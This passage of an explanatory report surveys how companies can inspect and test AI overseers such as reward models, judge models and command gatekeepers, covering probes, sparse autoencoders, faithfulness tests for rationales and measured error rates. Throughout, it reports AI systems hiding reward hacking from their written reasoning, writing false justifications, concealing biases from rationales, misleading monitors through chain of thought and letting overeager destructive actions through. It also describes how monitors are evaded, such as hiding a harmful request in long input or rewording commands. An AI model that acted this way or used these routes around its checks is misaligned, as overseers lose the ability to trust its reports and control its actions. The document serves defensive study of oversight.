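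Even when the labels are correct, preference data records which answer won but not the difference that decided it (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). If a longer answer won, the annotator may have liked its detail or just its length. Annotators are also inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

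Outsiders often can't do any of this work. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. A company that uses a general-purpose model as its gatekeeper usually has no access to the model's training data.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold:

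score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on examples with known answers. To build a probe for unfair verdicts, a researcher collects a judge's activations on fair and unfair verdicts and finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to test whether judges that give wrong verdicts lack the information for the right ones. They tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better. The verdicts agreed with human labels 46 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 85 percent.

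Some of that gain came from length, since shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The gain disappeared on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time.

Probes can also flag unreliable verdicts in advance. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the activations of four judge models to predict whether each will change its verdict when the two answers swap places. An operator could send the cases where a change is predicted to a person.

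Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can decode, activity that influences the judge's verdict, and information that the judge used to reach it. Their probes show only that the information can be decoded, so they don't establish that a judge "knew" the right answer and ignored it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* can reveal patterns that nobody specified, whereas a probe finds only what it was built to detect. It is a small network trained to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then to rebuild the original activations accurately from that list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a refusal or a legal term. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

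Shi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two reward models with about one and three billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. The researchers ranked the features by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the top ones were to safety, and kept 32.

Such names can mislead because they describe the texts that activate a feature, not its effect on an answer's score. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature was more active in the preferred answers, perhaps because good refusals mention the harm involved.

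There is less evidence on other overseers. *NExT-Guard* (2026) takes features from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and uses them to flag unsafe text as a model writes it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) relates features to the errors of ordinary text classifiers, such as one that sorts news articles by topic. For chat models, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that individual features remain hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour.

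### Changing the activity and watching the verdict

Researchers test whether a piece of internal activity affects the verdict by changing that activity while the model runs. They can *steer* the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, *ablate* a pattern by removing it, or *patch* in activations from a different run.

*Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of models that rate summaries, measures the effect of a patch as

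effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Suppose a judge rates a clean summary 4 and a corrupted copy 2. The researcher reruns the judge on the corrupted copy, replacing one layer's activations with those from the clean run. If the rating rises to 3.5, the effect is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so that layer's clean activations were enough to restore three quarters of the difference.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cues that should not influence an AI judge's scores. For example, a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful cut one judge's scores by an average of about 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. For three kinds of negative cue, the researchers found the direction in which the cue shifted the judge's activations. Adding that shift to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score as if the cue were present. Subtracting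 the shift when the cue was present brought the score back to nearly normal.

Any large disturbance might change a score, so Xu and colleagues also added random shifts of the same size. These had at most a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to control the bias, but that the cue may also influence the judge in other ways.

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the judges' bias towards an answer's position by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. They also tested a common method that estimates each component's contribution without changing anything, and its ranking correlated only weakly (0.31) with the components' measured effects. An inspector who receives a chart of such estimates should ask for an intervention to check them.

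The judges and reward models in these experiments are all graders. None of the studies intervened inside a gatekeeper that approves an agent's commands.

### A worked check: does the grader favour long answers?

A company that suspects its reward model prefers long answers needs to compare the rewards for answers that differ in length but not in correctness. A correlation between length and reward would not be enough evidence, because longer answers may also be better.

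In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded answers averaged 477 words, and the unpadded correct ones averaged 171. An unbiased grader should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

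To find the model's *length direction*, they averaged its activations for the padded answers and for the short correct ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length one. Calling this direction p, they removed it from an answer's activations h:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations extend in the length direction. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but this example uses an invented model with two. Its reward is twice the first activation plus the second. The short correct answer has activations (3.8, −1.6) and the padded one has (5.6, 0.8). Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (1.8, 2.4), and dividing by its magnitude, 3, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the example finds and tests the direction on the same answers.

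| Answer | Activations | Reward | After removing p | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (3.8, −1.6) | 6 | (3.2, −2.4) | 4 |
| Long, correct | (5.6, 0.8) | 12 | (3.2, −2.4) | 4 |
| Long, wrong | (3.2, 2.6) | 9 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |

At first, the long wrong answer scores 9 and the short correct one scores 6. Without the length direction, the long wrong answer scores 1 and the short correct one scores 4, and the two correct answers tie. Because removing this direction reversed the ranking, the company can conclude that activity in it was affecting the result.

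With a real model, the company should find the direction on one set of questions and test it on another. It should also remove random directions, which should make little difference, and check that the grader still works on unrelated tasks. Removing the length direction from the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested lowered their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

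The bias may also run in the opposite direction from the one suspected. An older model favoured long answers, as expected, but several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Subtracting points for length would have made the newer graders worse.

Removing a shortcut does not necessarily improve a grader's judgement. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, removing the length direction changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but left agreement with human labels unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length can discard useful content, and that training may then exploit another flaw in the grader. The method also works less well on less concrete biases. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from siding with users who were wrong, they could not do so without side effects such as less agreement with users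 who were right.

### Putting activations into words

Some recent methods describe activations in ordinary language. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as what topic that model is processing. Its builders train it on activations they already know the answers for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does not need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

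Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test without being true, because it only has to contain enough clues for the second model to identify the activation. Similarly, a luggage label identifies a suitcase without describing its contents.

Results from a related method support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which written descriptions identified the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

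Researchers have found other weaknesses:

- According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the confidence an oracle states is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.
- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts.
- *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that claims about general themes hold up more often than specific ones, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

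These studies concern general language models, not overseers. AuditBench, a set of models with planted hidden behaviours, tests whether AI auditors can use such tools. For now, an inspector could use a description to form a hypothesis, for example that a judge is responding to an author's reputation, and then test it with an intervention.

### When the overseer is itself a probe

A probe can also serve as the overseer. The governed system already computes its activations, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model that reads the same requests, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

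The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails on long inputs. Suppose an attacker hides a harmful 100-token request in 899,900 tokens of harmless code. If each harmful token scores +10 and each harmless one −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code alone. In the tests, this probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of very long ones.

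One remedy is to flag the input if any short stretch of it scores highly. But a long harmless input contains many stretches, and any of them may cause a false alarm. The selected probe handles this better by taking a weighted average within each ten-token window and using the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error |
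|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Simple probe, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

When another model disguised attacks by rewriting them as stories, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent.

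Google DeepMind and Anthropic both combine probes with language models. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage. It flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic and used about one-fortieth of the compute of an earlier Anthropic design.

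A probe outputs a score, such as 0.93, without a rationale, and its weights are thousands of unlabeled numbers. A probe that scores text in windows can at least record which window scored highest, so a reviewer knows where to look. In a system that combines a probe with a language model, the language model can write reasons for the cases that reach it, but someone would have to test whether those reasons reflect how it reached its decisions.

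The probe's weights also work only for the model whose activations it was trained on. When the company updates the governed system, it has to retest the probe and probably retrain it, so a decision record should include the versions of both the probe and the governed system.

### Readable or accurate?

If people must be able to explain certain decisions, as Robbins argues, a company should prefer an overseer whose rules people can read in full, even if it makes somewhat more mistakes. Readable rules also let people foresee failures that nobody has tested for. For example, anyone who reads the simple probe's formula can work out that a long input will hide a short attack, which test results on short inputs would not have revealed.

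The opposing view is that an overseer exists to prevent harm, and a clear rule that lets a harmful command through has failed. Readable rules can also give false confidence. Anthropic's documentation explains how to require human approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. The rule is easy to understand, but it does not match the same command if there is an option between the two words. A manager who read the rule might wrongly believe that a person approves every push.

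More sophisticated readable overseers have had problems too. *ConceptGuard* (2025) tried to build safety rules from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Many features had several meanings, which made it hard to write unambiguous rules.

Accuracy figures can also be misleading. On RewardBench 2, Mukherjee and Sitaram's length-only rule was 96 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for their best probe. A company that chose its grader on accuracy alone would have picked the rule, which ignores what the answers say. Anyone who reads the rule can see why it would fail elsewhere.

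The better choice depends on whether people can state the condition exactly. If nobody may ever delete the main branch, an administrator can write a fixed rule that runs before the classifier and can't be overridden by any exception, provided it covers every form of the command. But a fixed rule can't determine whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" authorises a particular deletion, so a more accurate model is preferable in such cases, provided the company keeps full records and checks the model for known shortcuts.

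In practice, cost may matter more than either consideration. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the selected probe, and people could read its prompt. The main argument for the probe was its lower price. A company that replaces a language model with a probe to save money should say so, and should keep the language model for decisions that someone may later have to explain.

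## Explaining single decisions and testing the explanations

A language model can write fluent reasons for any verdict, including a wrong one. If a company keeps a language model as its gatekeeper because someone may later ask for reasons, it has to check that those reasons are true. It also has to decide who the reasons are for, since an agent choosing its next command needs different information from an auditor checking the last one.

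### Who the explanation is for

An overseer can send its reasons to the system it governs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, uses a small model to review an agent's riskier actions before they run, as Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. (Codex's Auto-review is a separate product.) A command such as "python script.py" could do almost anything, so the reviewer can open the script and search the project before it decides. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation. The agent can then narrow the command, choose another tool or skip the step, often without interrupting the user.

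Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines, and about 7 percent of conversations in this mode involve at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. These figures come from the vendor and mostly measure convenience. Cursor would have to check what the agents did after each block to find out whether the explanations make agents safer.

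The explanation has to identify what the agent should change. In the branch deletion, an agent that is told "the request does not mention shared branches" can limit itself to the local copies or ask the user. If the explanation is only "destructive action blocked", the agent has to guess, and it might try rewording the command. But a detailed reason also helps an agent that is trying to evade the gatekeeper. Auto mode usually returns only a rule name, which gives less help to cooperative and evasive agents alike.

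Other recipients have different uses for an explanation:

| Recipient | Purpose | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Governed system | Choose a safer action | The part of the action that led to the block |
| User | Reword the request, approve the action or change a setting | What the gatekeeper took the request to authorise |
| Affected person | Correct an error or contest the decision | The information about them that counted, and every ground for the decision |
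| Engineer | Repair a rule or retrain the model | The rule, stage, score and versions, with an input that reproduces the verdict |
| Auditor | Judge whether the decision and its explanation were right | The full decision record and a way to rerun it |

The affected person may never have used the system. In the branch deletion, that person would be a colleague whose work disappeared and who would probably have no legal right to an explanation.

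### Rationales, rules and counterfactuals

A *written rationale* is the most flexible form of explanation. Unlike a fixed label, it can describe how the gatekeeper interpreted an ambiguous request. It is also the hardest to verify, because it can include considerations that had no effect on the verdict.

The name of *the rule that was applied* is shorter than a rationale and easier to compare with the written policy. The name is reliable if ordinary software applied the rule, but if a language model chose the name, as in auto mode, it is just a very short rationale and can be wrong in the same way.

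A *counterfactual* is the smallest change that would have altered the verdict, such as "the gatekeeper would have allowed this command if the request had named the shared server". Anyone who can rerun the gatekeeper can check a counterfactual by making the change. The operator can also find counterfactuals without asking the model for reasons, by editing inputs and seeing whether the verdict changes. Usually several different changes would have altered the verdict, and the smallest may be useless to the recipient, as when an applicant is told "you would have qualified if you were a citizen" and cannot act on it.

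Language models are not always good at writing counterfactuals. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave models the rules, the request and the refusal from systems that control access to software or decide eligibility for public benefits. When three small models had to tell the requester exactly what to change, their advice got the request approved in only 17 to 21 percent of cases.

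#### True reasons that do not help

A correct explanation can be too incomplete to act on. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The model correctly explains only that the assets are too high, so the family brings them under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the home.

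Arunkumar V calls the missing property *recourse validity*. If a decision rule D denies a request x, the explanation is valid if D would allow some request y that asks for the same thing as x and differs from it only in factors that the explanation cites. One true reason is therefore enough only if it shares a factor with every other reason for the refusal. The family's two reasons share no factor, so neither is enough alone.

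This situation is common. In six of the seven rule systems tested, no single reason was enough in at least 95 percent of the refusals that had two or more reasons. The strongest models gave valid explanations in 92 to 99 percent of such cases, and small open models in 23 to 70 percent. The strongest models' average fell to 84 percent when a refusal had four or more reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90 percent. Three small models did better still, averaging 95 percent, when the prompt included a complete list of reasons computed from the rules.

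The length limit affected the usefulness of the explanations more than the intended reader did. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. When the prompt instead asked for an explanation to the applicant, at any length, nine of eleven small models gave more useful answers. Most of that gain disappeared when the prompt addressed the applicant but kept the length limit. A company should therefore not reuse a short log entry as its explanation to the person affected.

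These systems follow exact rules, so a program can list every reason for a refusal. No program can do that for a gatekeeper that interprets written instructions, but leaving out reasons causes the same problem there. A command that deletes a shared branch and skips code review breaks two rules, and an agent told about only one will probably be blocked again. Listing every reason weakens security, as Arunkumar V notes, because it reveals more of the policy to anyone probing it.

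### Why a fluent rationale can be unfaithful

If a model gives its verdict before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have produced the verdict. Auto mode's second stage avoids this by writing its reasoning before its verdict. Even then, the model may already be likely to reach a particular verdict when it starts writing, and nothing in the process checks the written reasons against the computation that determines the verdict.

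Training can widen the gap between the reasons an AI system gives and the actual causes of its decisions. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing its task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest version, if breaking the rule adds a reward g, and the monitor catches the violation with probability p and imposes a penalty L, training favours the violation whenever g > pL. Baum argues that training can also favour *motivated reasoning*, which works towards a convenient conclusion, even if nobody grades the reasoning, because rewarding an action also makes the excuses that led to it more likely.

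Baum's argument is theoretical and concerns agents, but an overseer could face similar incentives. If a company rewarded its gatekeeper for rarely interrupting users, training might strengthen any reasoning that leads to approval.

### What experiments have found

Before 2025, researchers had shown that models could justify biased answers without mentioning the bias. To test whether a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, affected the answer, they had also cut the text short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. More recent experiments apply similar methods to models trained to reason at length and to models that judge other models' work.

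In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

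An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still be faithful. Exame also reports a 2026 reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent.

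#### Judges that do not mention what swayed them

The rationales of judge models resemble an overseer's more closely. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They added invented labels, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. Only the labels changed, so any systematic change in the verdicts had to come from them.

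On factual questions, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the text labelled as newer. On creative writing, it moved Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points. The date did not appear in any of the reasons either model gave. Two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned it in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but their verdicts still moved by more than 30 points. On creative writing, the date appeared in none of Gemma 3's reasons and 5 percent of Qwen3's, but it still affected both models' verdicts.

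A reviewer who read only the rationales would therefore have missed most of the bias. Each condition used 100 pairs of texts, and all six judges are older than the models companies now use as gatekeepers. Newer models may have different rates, but the method still works on them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to make AI judges' reasons more faithful. Five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, each falsely labelled with the kind of software that wrote it. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, although the summaries were unchanged.

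To fix this, the researchers had each judge first write notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, without giving a verdict. The software then locked the notes, and the judge scored the summaries from the notes alone. The scores determined the verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed only 5 to 22 percent of their verdicts after the reveal.

Asking for structured reasoning without locked notes did not have the same effect. Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text to see whether judges would reward its length and then praise it as detail. The padding was echoed in 30 to 55 percent of explanations from judges that gave a direct verdict, 48 to 70 percent from those told to reason through a list of criteria without locked notes, and 15 to 26 percent from those with locked notes. The experiments covered only summaries, and the paper gives no uncertainty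 ranges, so a company would have to test the procedure on its own gatekeeper, for instance by having it quote the words in the user's request that authorise a deletion before it scores the command.

#### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google suggests why grading a model's written reasoning to improve it can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

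Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the model did not take fewer of them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

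Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy, which is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

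The same caution applies to an overseer. A company might reward its gatekeeper for rationales that cite the correct rule and never mention irrelevant details. The gatekeeper could learn to omit those details from its rationales even when they still influence its verdicts.

### Three ways to test an explanation

All three tests below treat the overseer as a black box and rerun the same version of it on stored inputs.

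#### Changing the cited factor

If a gatekeeper blocked a command because it targeted a shared server, pointing the same command at a local copy should lift the block. To test a set of rationales this way, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw blocked commands at random and rerun each stored input ten times. Keep those that produce a block at least nine times, until there are 100.
2. In each input, change only the factor that the rationale cites. Rerun it ten times and take the majority verdict.
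3. As a control, return to the original input, change a neutral detail such as the name of a branch, and rerun it.
4. If changing the cited factor did not lift the block, look in the written policy for another ground that applies. Change that factor alone, then change both together.

The reruns in the first step matter because some verdicts change from run to run, which Cursor calls "flapping". Gomes and McPeak found that when a reviewer allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or prompt was usually too vague. The tester should report how many cases had changing verdicts, since no stated reason can fully explain a verdict that changes by chance.

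The results below are invented for illustration. In the control, changing a neutral detail lifted 2 of the 100 blocks.

| What lifted the block | Cases | What this means for the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the cited factor alone | 62 | It named a factor the verdict depended on |
| Only changing both the cited factor and another one | 14 | It was true but incomplete |
| Changing the other factor alone, but not the cited one | 6 | It named a factor that made no difference |
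| None of these changes | 18 | The tester found no sign that the cited factor mattered |

Suppose the company decided in advance that the rationales would fail if more than 10 of the 100 cited a factor with no demonstrable effect. In this case 24 did (6 + 18), so the rationales fail. With a random sample of 100, the true rate is probably between about 17 and 33 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure.

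The 14 incomplete rationales do not count towards this failure, because the cited factor alone would have been enough to block the command. They do matter if the company tells users that they can get a command approved by fixing what the rationale cites, which would be untrue for 38 of the 100 users. The explanation in Arunkumar V's housing case was incomplete in the same way, and a tester who stopped after the second step would have wrongly called it false.

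A person should read the edited inputs before counting the last 18 cases, because the edit may have failed to remove the factor. For example, a second file may also have named the shared server. Some rationales, such as "this command seems risky overall", cite nothing that a tester could change. The company should count these rationales as failures, because otherwise vague answers could improve the gatekeeper's results.

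#### Changing an uncited factor

A rationale can also mislead by leaving out a factor that influenced the decision. To check for this, the tester lists factors that should have no influence under the policy. For a gatekeeper, these might include the user's name, a polite phrase in the request, or a claim, in a comment inside the command, that the security team has approved it. The tester then runs each input with and without one of these factors, keeping everything else the same, and compares the verdicts with those from reruns of the unchanged input.

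Marioriyad and colleagues provide two measures. The *verdict shift rate* measures how far the verdicts move when the factor changes, and the *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of rationales that mention the factor. The explanations fail if the verdicts move clearly more than they do on plain reruns and the rationales do not mention the factor. If the rationales do mention it, the explanations may be honest, but the gatekeeper is still deciding on the wrong grounds and needs repair.

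The tester has to choose the factors carefully, because every verdict depends on many background conditions and no readable explanation could list them all. For example, a rationale for allowing a deletion need not mention that the command was spelled correctly. A good result also covers only the factors the tester thought of. However, this test can reveal an improper influence on auto mode's one-token approvals, which have no rationale to check.

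#### Predicting new verdicts

An explanation of how an overseer decides should help people predict its later decisions. To check this, a tester writes new cases related to the original, including some without the factor cited in the explanation, and runs the overseer on them. One group of readers sees the original case, its verdict and the explanation, while a comparison group sees only the case and verdict. Both groups then predict the verdicts in the new cases. The explanation fails if the group that saw it predicts no more accurately than the comparison group.

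Half of the new cases should be ones the overseer blocks. If the overseer allowed 97 percent of the cases, a reader who always predicted "allow" would score 97 percent without understanding anything. The readers should resemble the people who will receive the explanations, because an engineer who knows the policy may predict well without them.

An incomplete explanation can pass a prediction test. A reader who is told only that the family's assets are over the housing limit will correctly predict a refusal for any family with similar assets, but will not know that owning a home is a separate obstacle. The new cases therefore have to include families who own a home but whose assets are under the limit.

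#### Asking another model to check

Running these tests on every explanation would be slow, so a company may want a second model to review the explanations. Its reviews depend heavily on how the question is worded. Arunkumar V asked three judges whether the reasons in an explanation were true. They rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating useful explanations from useless ones.

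The researcher also asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. Given one useful and one useless explanation chosen at random, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, would rate the useful one higher about 97 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the weakest judge. A company can use such a judge for routine screening once it has compared the judge's ratings with the results of actual reruns.

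### Should reviewers rely on imperfect rationales?

The case for reading a model's reasoning is that it often contains evidence found nowhere else. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that a monitor reading an agent's chain of thought could catch far more reward hacking than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even though the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. According to Mowshowitz, Google calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques. Google's alignment team, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, expects readable reasoning to help investigators work out what went wrong after an incident. A 2025 METR post titled "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" takes the same position, and is cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

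Even Google's damaged training run gives this view some support. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs contain a shortcut and that the model never mentions a shortcut it did not take. If 11.2 percent of shortcuts go unmentioned, about 911 runs would mention no shortcut, and 11 of those, or 1.2 percent, would contain one. If 36.4 percent go unmentioned, the figure would be 36 out of 936, or 3.9 percent. A chain of thought that mentions no shortcut would still lower the chance of one from 10 percent to 3.9 percent, but that is about three times the chance at the lower rate.

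That calculation assumes the reviewer reads the text without being persuaded by it. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives reason to doubt this. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated security tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51 percent when it was also given the full chain of thought.

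OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation for the decline. The result may not hold for an unrelated monitor, because the two models are closely related and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The result does fit the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's reasoning also misled monitors.

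Newer models can also control the reasoning they write. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A model that can disguise its reasoning on request may seldom do so otherwise, but this ability makes an innocent-looking rationale weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

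Both sides have good evidence, and much of their disagreement is about how reviewers use a model's rationale. An admission is a strong reason to investigate, because a model has little to gain from a false one. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence and should not make reviewers less suspicious, since an honest model and a misleading one could both write it.

A company can require the reviewer, whether a person or a model, to record a verdict after seeing only the actions. The reviewer then reads the rationale and may add a flag but not remove one. In the institute's test, this rule would have kept the monitor's misses at or below 19 percent, because the monitor could not have withdrawn a correct warning after reading the chain of thought.

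The rule leads to some false alarms that an honest rationale would have cleared up. In those cases, the reviewer can check the facts in the rationale against an independent source. If the agent wrote that it was deleting branches it had created itself, the reviewer can look up who created them in the server's log and clear the flag if the log matches. Where no such source exists, the flag stands and a person has to decide, so the company needs to know how many extra false alarms it is accepting for each violation it catches.

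## Measuring how often the overseer is wrong

A company has to measure two error rates to find out how many false alarms it accepts for each violation its overseer catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer blocks or flags. The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. An overseer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

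### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions for its March 2026 figures. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, many of them disguised.

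| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 95% interval, both stages | 0.3–0.5% | 9–30% | 4–7% |

The intervals are calculated from the size of each set and are not Anthropic's own. They give the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which could come from a classifier that misses one harmful action in eleven or one that misses almost one in three.

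The second stage reduced wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also let through about 4 percent of the synthetic leaks that reached it and about 11 percent of the overeager actions. The difference fits Anthropic's finding that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

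The 52 actions are also ones that somebody noticed. If the actions that people overlook are harder for the classifier to catch too, the true miss rate is higher than 17 percent.

Outside tests have produced very different figures. According to Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research measured a miss rate of 7 percent on synthetic attacks, down from 12 percent before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81 percent of harmful actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's to the different workload. Because a miss rate depends on the cases tested, a company should ask how closely those cases resemble its own.

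### The comparison with 1,053 testers

In the experiment where only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 percent) refused a dangerous command, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic published these totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so readers can calculate how many both stopped and how many neither stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
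|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would still have left 110 misses. People who click through prompts would therefore add little protection, since they mostly catch what the classifier already catches.

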